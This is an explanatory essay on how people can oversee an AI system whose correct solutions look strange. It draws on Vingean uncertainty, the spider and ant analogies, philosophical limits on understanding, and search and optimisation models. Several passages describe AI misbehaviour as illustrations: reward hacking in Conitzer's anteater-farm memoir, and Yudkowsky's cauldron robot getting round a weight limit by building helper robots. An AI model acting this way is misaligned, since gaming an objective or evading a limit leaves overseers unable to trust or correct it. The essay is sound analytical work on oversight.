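# Why a more intelligent agent's correct solutions can look strange, and how people can oversee them

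## What does it mean for a correct solution to look strange?

A beginner watching a strong chess program cannot predict its next move, and often cannot see why the move is good even after it is played. Sometimes the move looks like a mistake. The beginner still expects the program to win, and is usually right. People are in a similar position when they oversee an AI system that is better than they are at some task. Someone has to decide whether to use the system's solution, such as a piece of software or a treatment plan. The solution may work for reasons that person cannot see, or it may look convincing and fail. Learning how to make such decisions well is one of the central problems of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm.

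In *Belief in Intelligence*, AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains how a beginner can expect a stronger chess player to win without being able to predict that player's moves. Suppose Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player trying to guess the next move can only choose the best move they can find themselves, so they make the same guess whether Kasparov or Mr. G is to play. Their forecasts differ only for the result, where they give Kasparov a higher probability of winning. Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but can predict the arrival, because they believe the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads.

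The page *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky set out much of his vocabulary, names this state after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vingean uncertainty means being unable to predict a smarter agent's actions but still able to predict that it will reach its goal. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997, to explain why the actions are unpredictable. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by copying it.

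In a thought experiment from Arbital, an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is identical for both programs, yet the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. Deep Blue plays the move that it estimates has the best chance of winning, so if it plays a move the observer thought unlikely, the observer should conclude that the move is probably better than it looks. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it was picked by chance, and the observer still has good reason to rate it low.

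An odd move from a strong player is therefore some evidence that the move serves the player's goal, but it is evidence that the move serves the observer's goal only if the two goals match. Arbital's example takes the perspective of Deep Blue's opponent, for whom the surprise means that the game is about to get worse. In chess everybody knows what the program is trying to do, and the visitor knows what the friend is trying to do. An overseer of a general-purpose AI system may not be able to assume that they know the system's goal.

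### Being sound and looking sound

An overseer is a person, a group or a weaker AI system that decides whether to accept a more capable system's solution. Examples include a programmer reviewing a machine-written patch and a hospital committee considering a treatment recommended by a model. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) mentions military logistics, financial risk and critical infrastructure among the matters on which a model may advise, and argues that "the model said so" cannot settle a question with serious consequences. To reach a decision, the overseer can use the solution, perhaps an explanation of it, some knowledge of the subject, and whatever tests there is time to run.

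A solution is sound if it achieves what its overseers want, whether or not they can tell. Whether it *looks* sound is a separate matter, and depends on who is looking. A sacrifice that baffles a beginner may be routine to a grandmaster, though it is the same move with the same consequences. Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations, here with a chess move as the solution and an overseer who goes by appearance alone:

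| | Looks sound to the overseer | Looks unsound to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | Correct acceptance: an obvious winning capture | False rejection: a winning sacrifice whose point lies many moves ahead |
| **Unsound** | False acceptance: a natural capture that walks into a trap | Correct rejection: a plain blunder |

False acceptance means approving an unsound solution, which can cause harm such as a crashed system or an injured patient. The harm can continue for some time, since people seldom keep watching something they have approved. False rejection means refusing a sound solution. Its harm is easier to overlook, because nobody sees the cures a rejected treatment would have produced, and the overseer may never find out that the verdict was wrong.

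Simple arithmetic shows how to weigh the risk of accepting an unsound solution against the risk of refusing a sound one. Let *p* be the probability that the solution is sound, *B* the benefit if it is and *H* the harm if it is not, and count a refusal as zero. Accepting is then worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the overseer should accept anything more likely sound than not. If the harm would be nine times the benefit, *p* has to exceed 90%. An overseer can avoid ever accepting an unsound solution by refusing everything, or ever refusing a sound one by accepting everything, so a low measured rate of one error means little without the rate of the other.

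The hard part is estimating *p*. An overseer who cannot follow a solution may have little to go on except how it looks and how well the system has done before. In chess, the system's record is enough. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) observes that even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain why an engine prefers one move to another in a complex position, and that people trust the move because the engine wins. But chess games end within hours, and nobody disputes who won. It is harder to build such a reliable record for bridge designs or economic policies, because the results may take decades to arrive and people may still disagree about them.

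### Three degrees of strangeness

A correct solution can be beyond an overseer's grasp to different degrees, which call for different remedies. It may be *unforeseen*, meaning the overseer would not have thought of it. It may be *unconvincing*, meaning the overseer would not expect it to work even after seeing it. Or it may be *incomprehensible*, meaning the overseer could not understand why it works even when given every relevant fact.

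A correct solution is strange in the full sense if the overseer would not have expected it and it also does not look as if it should work. Solutions that are only unexpected are common. Most people have failed to solve a puzzle and then seen at once that the printed answer is right. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific version, taken from earlier work by Artiles and colleagues, in which research directions are coherent but existing research communities are unlikely to come up with them. Once somebody has formulated such an idea, human scientists can assess it like any other, so the surprise does no lasting harm to oversight.

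Yudkowsky's standard illustration of an unconvincing solution is the air conditioner. Ask somebody in the tenth century how a person of the twentieth might cool a house, and the answers may be clever: build somewhere colder, or divert a stream through the living room. An air conditioner will not be among them. More to the point, if the tenth-century observer somehow came across an exact blueprint, it would not look like a device for cooling anything. The machine depends on facts the observer lacks, such as that a gas heats up under compression and cools as it expands, and that electricity can drive the compressor. (The century varies with the telling. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* has the eleventh, and Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) the thirteenth.)

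The observer in this story lacks knowledge. Tenth-century people had the same kind of brain as twentieth-century engineers, and Arbital's version specifies that nobody runs the machine for them or explains it. Either would help a good deal, since cold air from the vent would show that the machine works and a course in physics would show why. Without such help, the observer is in a worse position than the usual telling of the story brings out. They couldn't tell the blueprint from a drawing of an equally elaborate box that does nothing, because both would look wrong to someone who lacks the relevant facts.

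People disagree about whether any sound solution would be incomprehensible to humans in general, rather than just to a particular person at a particular time. Those who compare a human facing a superior machine to a spider facing a human have this general incomprehensibility in mind. The philosopher Colin McGinn holds that the way human minds are built prevents them from solving certain philosophical problems, including how mind and body are related. The physicist David Deutsch holds the opposite. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted at length in the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he answers the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch argues that if humans lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If no amount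 of computing could make up the difference, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation humans could ever reach, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

Readers of the post disputed both parts of the argument. One replied that human memory is finite and nobody can wipe and reload a brain, so a limit on quantity becomes a limit on which theories a person can entertain. Another distinguished computing from understanding, arguing that a person with an endless notebook and endless time could work out an enormous value of a mathematical function step by step and still not understand the result. A third imagined walking a kindergarten child through the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic. The child could carry out every operation without knowing its purpose. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast put a blunter objection to Deutsch himself. The host said that more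 than a fifth of Americans in a national literacy survey scored at a level where people cannot reliably total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could all explain quantum computing.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter to an overseer. Deutsch's argument is about what people could understand in principle, with as much time and machinery as they need, but an overseer has a deadline. If a solution would take thirty years of study to follow and the decision is due on Friday, the solution is incomprehensible in practice, which is consistent with Deutsch's argument.

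Pierucci and colleagues consider the stronger possibility that a language model might use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They argue in part that there are only as many finite descriptions as whole numbers, but an idealised, continuous space of internal states has more possible properties than that, so most of those properties have no description. This shows that alien concepts could exist, but not that any trained model contains one, which they treat as an open empirical question.

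The most famous recent candidate for an incomprehensible solution seems to be one that nobody has followed *yet*. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It proves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers thin out. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step, and runs to 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files, according to *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante. A day later the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Yet Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge conceded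 he was not expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

So mathematicians knew that the proof was sound before anybody could say why it worked. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) calls such a finding "potential" progress, which becomes actual progress when people can explain it, criticise it and build on it. That may not take long here, since length alone is poor evidence that a solution is beyond human understanding. Within nine days, Datta (2026) reported in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Earlier, in October, OpenAI had published a 49-page machine-made proof of a weaker relative of the hypothesis. Superinteressante writes that a few weeks later the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had condensed that argument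 to half a page.

### Which overseer, and in which domain

Yudkowsky also has terms for the situation that produces strange solutions. Cognitive uncontainability means that an overseer cannot survey all the strategies open to an agent in some domain, and should therefore expect unforeseen solutions. Strong uncontainability means that even an overseer who is told the strategy would not expect it to work without learning further facts. People in the tenth century were in this position relative to people in the twentieth. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that an overseer who does not know all the rules of a domain cannot easily set a low upper limit on how well the agent might do there.

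Both conditions are relative to a particular agent, overseer and domain. No agent is uncontainable at tic-tac-toe, because the game is small enough to explore completely, and a person who knows the basic strategies can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Arbital calls a domain rich when extra computing power keeps finding better solutions, and predicts uncontainability in rich domains. A difficult domain is not necessarily rich. If it has one excellent solution among countless equally useless ones, with nothing to guide the search, a superior intelligence may do no better than a person. Well-established science also lets people rule out some outcomes. Chemists, for example, can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

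An agent also does not have to be smarter than its overseer to be uncontainable. Arbital notes that a program of less than human ability can still surprise people by searching a part of the possibilities that humans handle badly, and suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. An overseer therefore cannot infer from a solution's strangeness that a smarter agent produced it.

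The boundary of a domain can also be less firm than it looks. Even tic-tac-toe is simple only while the agent can't act outside the game, for instance by bribing or distracting the other player. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky singles out the human mind as a domain that people understand poorly, and cites optical illusions and hypnosis as signs of how oddly it can respond to input. This matters for oversight because overseers use their own minds to judge solutions.

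## What does the comparison between a spider and a human show?

People sometimes compare a human facing a very capable AI system to an animal, such as a spider, facing a human. They do this to show how badly an overseer's own mind might limit their judgement.

Suppose a spider needs more flies and a human is willing to help. The spider knows only about webs, such as where to hang one and how a struggling fly feels through the silk. If it could expect any help from the human, it would expect a bigger web or one in a better corner. The human might instead leave rotting fruit nearby as bait, or breed flies in a jar and open the lid every morning. Both methods depend on how flies feed and reproduce, which plays no part in building webs. The spider could not have predicted the jar, and it could not recognise the jar as help once it was there, because nothing about a jar resembles a way of catching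 flies.

The web may even be part of how the spider judges. According to Quanta Magazine, the biologists Japyassú and Laland argue that a web is at least an adjustable part of the spider's senses, and at most an extension of its thinking. If they are right, a human who cleared away the web to make room for a better supply of flies would also remove some of what the spider needs in order to notice the improvement.

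As an argument about AI, the comparison runs as follows:

1. A spider can judge ways of catching flies only by what it knows of webs.
2. Some of the best ways open to a human depend on facts that have nothing to do with webs.
3. So the spider can neither predict those ways nor recognise them as help.
4. A sufficiently capable AI system would stand to its human overseers as the human stands to the spider.
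5. So its overseers could neither predict some of its best solutions nor recognise them as help.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on step 4. The spider story is not evidence for step 4 and only illustrates what the relation would be like if step 4 held. The relation would be uncomfortable, because the spider also can't tell a human who has come to breed flies from one who has come to vacuum the corner. It has to either flee from both and lose the flies, or trust both and risk being killed.

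### Humans in the service of ants

The fullest published argument of this kind is *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. He uses an analogy because a human author cannot give a direct example of an option that no human could have thought of. He imagines that ants have aligned humans with the ants' interests, and writes seven short memoirs in the voices of these humans. "Aligned" here means that the humans do what the ants would want *by the ants' own concepts*, which may differ from what a kind human would think good for ants. Conitzer assumes that each arrangement works as designed and asks whether the ants should be glad of it.

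In the first memoir, humans build bridges for ant colonies and spear anteaters, and have never studied anything else. When ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do, or whether the deaths call for a response. They carry on with their tasks while the colonies collapse. The ants get the kind of help they could ask for, but not the benefit of anything the humans might have discovered by investigating the world.

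The humans of the second memoir are free to act as they like, and they get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters. So they farm anteaters across much of the land, drop them beside the colonies and spear them. Some of the anteaters eat many ants before the humans kill them. This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used to judge a task without achieving the task's purpose. Conitzer contrasts it with the standard example in AI safety, a machine that turns every available resource into paperclips, where the reader can see at once what went wrong. The ants could not have foreseen anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards.

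Tighter rules might prevent such farms, but they have a drawback. In the third memoir, the humans may study in their spare time, but their work for the ants stays the same. They soon identify a fungus that is killing the colonies, do nothing about it, and have more spare time as the ants die off. Conitzer suggests such an arrangement could result from training a system on demonstrations of approved actions, or from forbidding it to act on theories its overseers can't understand.

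Conitzer next considers humans who may only give advice. After much effort, they learn to tell the ants where food and predators are. Sometimes the ants still die, because an ant that knows where a predator is can't always avoid it. The humans cannot explain infectious disease to the ants at all. Conitzer compares this arrangement to proposals for AI systems that only answer questions, including a detailed one called "Scientist AI".

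In the fifth memoir, humans may act on what they have learned, but only in ways the ants could recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, since ants could recognise being steered somewhere else, but they can't use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies collapse. The rule might not prevent abuse either. Conitzer points out that a human could steer healthy ants towards an anteater for the pleasure of killing the anteater at the last moment.

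In the sixth, the ants finally do well. A few things, above all the Ant Hill, are sacred and the humans may not modify them, but they may do as they see fit with everything else. They fill Mars with laboratories, spread through the galaxy, and work on steering the Earth to safety as the sun ages, all to protect one species on one planet. But no ant may ever live in space, even if the ants might have liked to, because that would require a modified ant hill. Conitzer grants that some people would find this acceptable, but he doubts that anyone could neatly separate what is sacred from what may be changed. A sacred concept may also match nothing in the world. For example, if people care about what happens to ghosts, it is unclear what a system should do once it works out that there are no ghosts.

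The last memoir is by an engineer who builds spaceships for ants. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. The Council gave up asking them long ago and now interprets their behaviour. It has decided, controversially, that certain ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. The ants in this story have lost control over their future. Conitzer also doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand such possibilities would have to be different from what they are. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would mostly be following its own opinion of what is good for them.

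If the humans are allowed to help only in ways that ants can understand, the fungus kills the colonies. When they are allowed to do more, the ants can't check on them. Ants can't run trials to compare results, as people routinely do, but such trials would help them a good deal. They would see that colonies given the antifungal survived while untreated colonies died, which would be a reason to allow more of it even if they didn't understand what it was. Comparing colonies with and without human guardians would also expose the anteater farms. These trials would work only for effects that show up soon enough, and only if the humans did not rig them.

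Conitzer asks why talented researchers work on methods that fail so badly in his memoirs. He answers that they may expect AI to end up only somewhat ahead of humans, at a level that a gifted person could almost reach in one subject after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions. He finds it hard to believe that AI will stop there, because humans appeared too recently to be near the limit of possible intelligence, and after a century of quantum physics they still lack a good intuitive grasp of it.

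He thinks it is more realistic to expect an AI system that is vastly better than humans at some things and worse at others. Such a system might quickly deploy an organism that kills everyone, yet be unable to develop a truly new scientific theory. A shallow imitator of humans could be similarly dangerous because of its speed and scale. Other researchers may be thinking of a system that is not superintelligent but could build one that is. People would hope for its help, but it would probably know as little as they do about how things look to a superintelligence. Or the system might surpass people intellectually but have no idea what it is like to be human, in which case its overseers would have information it needs.

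Conitzer also acknowledges that researchers may be working where the problems are concrete enough to study, and that some of the outcomes in the memoirs might be good enough to accept. He thinks the larger problem will require progress on some of the hardest questions in philosophy, including whether there are objective facts about right and wrong, but he does not call it hopeless. Because he takes the gap between ants and humans as given, step 4 of the spider argument still needs other support.

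### What people can do that spiders cannot

Spiders have no language, so the human cannot tell the spider about the jar. Spiders also cannot ask questions, run experiments or build instruments, and they did not design the human. Conitzer concedes that ants could never have brought about his scenario, but says he is interested only in what the result would look like. An overseer has more reason to care who built whom, because people choose how to train an AI system and which of its outputs to act on, and they can require it to present its work in a form they can check.

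Language and shared rules can let a person check a more intelligent agent's solution, which no demonstration could do for a spider. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of a chess program that explains its queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. A player who would never have found the sacrifice can confirm it by going through the replies. But the paper argues more broadly that some explanations will be too long to survey or too complex to follow. In principle, an engineer could convert any neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, and people could read every line without understanding the whole. So a person's advantage over the spider is greatest when the explanation is short.

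Experiments help even when nobody can follow the explanation. A spider that could keep a tally could approve the jar by comparing its catch in weeks with and without it, even if it knew nothing about how flies breed. Instruments let people compare more things. For example, a camera can turn infrared light, which people can't see, into a picture.

The comparison may understate how hard it is for humans and AI systems to understand each other's aims. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) points out that people have little trouble understanding why a spider spins a web, because spiders and humans are both animals with similar drives and many of the same needs, such as hunger. An AI system shares no ancestry with its overseers, so each may find the other's aims harder to understand. On the other hand, developers train language models on enormous quantities of human writing, whereas humans don't learn to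 think by studying spiders.

### Are some things beyond human understanding for good?

Language and tools clearly let people understand far more than they otherwise could. It is less clear whether they remove every limit. David Deutsch believes they do, while others think some limits are permanent.

Colin McGinn defines such a limit in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A kind of mind is *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping it. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) had earlier written of "epistemic boundedness", the thesis that the human mind's make-up limits which kinds of problem people can solve.

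McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas can only be copies of things it has perceived. Such a mind could never represent atoms, so it could never explain anything that atoms explain. It might still notice that something needed explaining, but it would stay puzzled forever. McGinn believes that people are in this position with regard to consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must give rise to consciousness, but that people who look inward find only their experiences, not the link between those experiences and the brain. He thinks that studying the brain from outside will not reveal the link either. Fodor, reviewing McGinn in the London Review of Books under the title *too hard for our kind of mind*, summarised his view as being that people are either not smart enough for the problem or "smart in the wrong way".

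The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, accepts that some phenomena might defy human understanding forever, but denies that McGinn has found one. He writes that an unaided brain probably could not grasp long division, and that people manage it by doing part of the work on paper. He also rejects the example of the monkey, which does not understand the answer about electrons but isn't baffled by the question, because it does not understand that either. Dennett argues that to make a convincing case, McGinn needs a creature that definitely understands a question and definitely could never understand the answer. McGinn offers the example of people born blind, who he says cannot grasp what it is like to see red. Dennett replies that McGinn has assumed this without arguing for it.

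Dennett's objection to the monkey example also applies to the spider, which does not wonder where flies come from. Human overseers set the task, so they nearly always have a question, such as whether a drug cures a disease or whether a bridge will stand. They are more like McGinn's puzzled mind, which can say what it wants explained but cannot find the explanation. Unlike the spider, they know what a good result would be and can look for signs of it.

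The physicist David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, makes a broader case for permanent limits on human understanding. He first argues that because brains use a great deal of energy, natural selection should have given humans little more intelligence than they needed to live as social omnivores on the African savanna. It would be surprising if that were enough to understand all of physical reality.

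Wolpert also makes a statistical argument using Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, after *n* identical results in a row, the probability that the next will be the same is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By Wolpert's count, billions of other species have lived, and none could fully understand reality. With *n* at one billion, the chance that humans are the exception is roughly one in a billion. Wolpert admits that the argument is crude, and it is weaker than that figure makes it seem. The rule treats humans as just another species, although they already differ from all the others in having science at all. Wolpert himself insists on this difference, citing the transformation of the planet as proof that no other species has a comparable science.

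Wolpert's most original argument concerns the form of mathematics. All human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet, as does human language. Wolpert asks whether it is just luck that a tool people developed for purposes such as talking around a campfire can express the deepest structure of the universe. An ant that could formulate the world's rules only as pheromone trails might think itself equally lucky. A single-celled paramecium cannot conceive of a question, and Wolpert suggests that there may be something just as basic to understanding that humans cannot conceive of. Nobody can give an example, because they would have to conceive of it first. One of his proposals for finding out is to ask more capable successors, whether biological or artificial.

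Dennett and Wolpert agree that writing and computers have vastly extended what people can do, but they draw opposite lessons from this, and neither proves his view. Dennett sees it as a reason not to declare any limit final, while Wolpert suspects that the tools have enlarged abilities people already had and have never added a new *kind* of ability.

Even if Wolpert is right about mathematics, AI systems may not escape the limit he describes. Digital computers also work by manipulating finite strings of symbols. If such strings capture only a sliver of reality, a digital AI system is confined to the same sliver, though it may search it much faster and more thoroughly than people can. Wolpert expects networks of AI systems that make binding contracts with one another to soon become unpredictable even in theory, because the contracts can contain any computer program and, by a known theorem,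 no general method can work out what every program will do. But that theorem limits machines as much as people, so it doesn't give machines any insight that humans lack.

### Minds on more than one scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that intelligence does not form a ladder like the one step 4 might bring to mind, with spiders near the bottom, humans well above them and AI higher still. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Since there are countless kinds of goal and environment, any single score depends on how somebody chose to weight them, and two equally reasonable formulas could give the same system very different scores. Humans do badly at many tasks that a different sort of creature might consider basic, such as sensing electric fields in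 water. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the AI researcher Jakub Pachocki similarly holds that machines can exceed humans in some dimensions and remain merely different in others.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within one domain. Their main example is the adversarial image, a picture altered so slightly that people see no change, though image-recognition software mislabels it. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the software was responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. This finding counts against critics who took such errors as proof that the software understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that it was using an alien method, which fails in different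 cases from the human one. People also have blind spots, as optical illusions show.

If an AI system's abilities are uneven, an overseer should not assume that all its odd proposals are signs of brilliance. The spider story leaves out a human who is expert at breeding flies but then sprays the windowsill with insecticide. A strange proposal from such a system might be a discovery or a blunder, and a good record on one kind of task is poor evidence of how it will do on another. The unevenness can also help the overseer, who may notice an error that the system is likely to miss.

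However, having many dimensions does not guarantee this advantage. If one system does at least as well as people at every task that matters, and better at some, it ranks above them however anyone weights the tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence roughly this way, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think an uneven profile is much more likely as long as machines and brains have different architectures. That is a prediction about how AI will develop, and the absence of a single scale does not show whether it is correct.

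The spider story illustrates two of the three degrees of strangeness, unforeseen solutions and unconvincing ones. A helper who knows relevant facts that the overseer lacks can produce both kinds, whether the overseer is a spider or a chemist. The story gives much weaker support to the idea that some solutions would be incomprehensible to people, since the spider's failure is permanent only because it cannot learn what it is missing, and people can learn, ask and test. Anyone who thinks that people still could not understand some sound solutions has to rely on arguments like McGinn's and Wolpert's, which make permanent limits plausible but don't identify a practical problem whose solution is beyond human understanding.

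## Why would a more capable agent's best solutions be unfamiliar?

A solution can surprise its overseers even if they are able to understand it. A capable agent may compare more options than people do, or know facts that they don't. It may choose much more extreme values for some quantities than a person would, and it has no built-in reason to share people's taste in designs. Overseers also tend to leave odd options out of their own search, so they are more surprised when the agent picks one.

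### Searching more options

Most people who need a design start from ones they know. Designs usually become familiar because they work, so a familiar design is likely to be better than a random untried one. But there are far more untried designs than familiar ones, so a system that can examine enough of them may find one that is better than any in use, even if most of those it examines are poor.

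A toy model shows how much searching this takes. Suppose the quality of options follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and measure quality in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. Unfamiliar options score 0 on average. There are also 1,000 familiar options, which score 1 on average. The best of 1,000 random draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so the best familiar option scores about 4.24. Whether the best unfamiliar option beats it depends on how many the system examines:

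| Unfamiliar options examined | Average score of the best one | Chance that it beats the best familiar option |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.85 | about 19% |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | about 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | about 92% |

A system that examines 10,000 unfamiliar options will usually recommend a familiar one. If it examines a million, it will nearly always recommend an unfamiliar one, even though the typical unfamiliar option is as poor as before. At about 50,000 unfamiliar options, the best familiar option and the best unfamiliar option have the same average score.

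Chen and Tyler (1999) give a formula for checking these scores. The best of *n* draws scores about Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/*n*)), where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the score that a single draw has probability *p* of falling below. The results are within about 0.02 of the averages in the table. For large *n*, the maximum is close to √(2 ln *n*) minus a small correction (Ma and Tian, 2025), so it grows very slowly. Examining a million options instead of 10,000 raises the best score by only one standard deviation. If familiar options were better by two standard deviations on average instead of one, the system would have to examine about seven million unfamiliar options to match the best familiar one.

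The model treats every option as an independent draw, but a million slight variants of one design are worth far fewer than a million independent draws. It also assumes that both groups have the same spread. If the unfamiliar options had a spread of 1.2, 10,000 of them would be enough to win (the best would average 4.62). If their spread were 0.8, even a million would not be enough (the best would average 3.89). The model also sets no upper limit on quality and assumes that the system scores every option without error. Nobody knows the right numbers for a real problem such as designing a drug. But the model does show that a system with no preference for strangeness can recommend strange things just because it looks at enough options.

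### Knowing facts that the overseer lacks

A system that knows more facts also has more options to search, because it can combine those facts. An air conditioner, for example, relies on several facts at once. Combinations like this made the twentieth century "strongly uncontainable" to the tenth, meaning that people in the tenth century could not have recognized some of its solutions as solutions even if they had been shown them.

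In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) estimated how many combinations of ideas a research community leaves unexplored. They broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring ideas, which can form about 3.35 million sets of three. One model estimated whether a set looked like it might appear in a real paper, and another estimated whether any group of existing researchers had the background to propose it. The "alien space" consists of the sets that scored well on the first estimate and badly on the second.

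They tested their scores by building them from papers published before 2025 and comparing them with papers from 2025. The sets they selected, less than 1% of those possible, appeared in the new papers at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For sets that were new in a stricter sense, the rate was only 3.24 times chance, even when they gave extra weight to ideas that nobody was well placed to have. So researchers do want to pursue some overlooked combinations, but these are much harder to pick out. Appearing in a paper also doesn't prove that an idea is right.

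Sometimes the overseer lacks a fact that other people know. A specialist in one field may find a proof strange because half of it comes from another. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compared public accounts of AI results on 11 research problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. The AI accounts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on a measure of how far a text connects different fields. They scored 1.18 lower on explaining methods and 0.72 lower on stating assumptions and limits, the information a reader from another field would most need. However, Ding measured how the texts present results, and a text that mentions many fields may describe a discovery that depended on only one.

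### Pushing quantities to extremes

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described another source of odd solutions in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, where the objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

A company might ask a planning system for the fastest possible delivery schedule. The objective depends only on delivery time, but the schedule also determines how much the drivers rest. Each hour of rest the system removes makes deliveries faster, so the best schedule by this objective has no rest. A human planner would stop cutting rest long before that point, because people know drivers need sleep even if nobody wrote it down.

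The system pushes variables to extremes because nothing in the objective penalises this. In the simplest case, where the objective rises or falls in a straight line with each variable and each variable has a fixed range, there is always a best solution with every variable at one end of its range. A variable that the objective leaves out goes to an extreme only if it is connected to one that the objective includes, as rest is connected to delivery time. The colour of the vans has no such connection, so it could end up as anything.

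The highest-scoring solution tends to lie at the edge of the possible solutions, where it looks to people like a bizarre version of what they asked for, or like something else entirely. Yudkowsky calls this problem *edge instantiation*. For example, a system told to produce as many smiles as possible might make them microscopic so that more would fit.

Yudkowsky expects simple repairs to fail, and gives the example of a robot that has to fill a cauldron. If more water always counts as better, the robot floods the building. Its owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, so it uses its allowance to build other robots, which carry the water instead. Next, the owner gives full marks once the cauldron holds four buckets, and no extra credit for more. The robot now calculates that it is 99.9% likely to have succeeded, and that building a few backup robots would raise this to 99.99%.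 Each rule excludes one extreme solution, but the best one left is also extreme. These are thought experiments, and Yudkowsky presents it as a hypothesis that such repairs will keep failing.

Two posts on the forum LessWrong question how general Russell's point is. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* notes that his point isn't obviously true when a system only has to bring some variables to ordinary values rather than maximise anything. The cauldron story suggests a limit to this reassurance, because a system can pursue an ordinary target with extraordinary thoroughness. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extreme values are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. Uncertainty does make a sensible planner leave margins, but only for the things its objective covers. A scheduler unsure about traffic would schedule earlier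 departures to protect its delivery times, and might cut rest further to do so.

An extreme solution can still be a good one. A bracket that a system has made as light as possible may be ugly, but it is sound as long as nobody cares how it looks. A schedule that gives drivers no rest is unsound because the drivers' wellbeing matters to people. The same process produces both, so an overseer has to find out what the extreme value affects before deciding whether it matters.

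### Ignoring human habits

People like designs that are simple, divide into separate parts and resemble earlier designs. These preferences save effort. An engineer can repair one part without thinking about the others, and a student can learn a new machine by comparing it with an old one. A system that can easily keep track of a thousand connected details gains less from such designs, and it may not produce them unless its objective or training rewards them.

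Mathematics gives some direct evidence. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook of geometry and number theory. For each proposition, a model saw only the statement and the definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions it could cite. Li and colleagues compared the model's choices with Euclid's proofs in a standard English edition.

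Definitions and basic assumptions made up 13% of the citations in the human proofs and about 40% in the proofs by Claude Opus 4.6. Where Euclid used a later theorem, the model often rebuilt the argument from the foundations. Li and colleagues think this is because mathematicians prove theorems partly to save themselves work later, whereas the models treated everything they were allowed to cite as equally good. Telling one of the models, GPT-6 Astra, to prefer established theorems made almost no difference.

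Li and colleagues compared two proofs by dividing the number of citations the proofs share by the number that appear in either. The result averaged about 0.68 between separate attempts by Opus and about 0.37 between Opus and Euclid. The higher figure partly reflects Opus's consistency with itself, but they found the same pattern between different models. They had only one human proof of each proposition, so their results don't show how much two human mathematicians would have differed.

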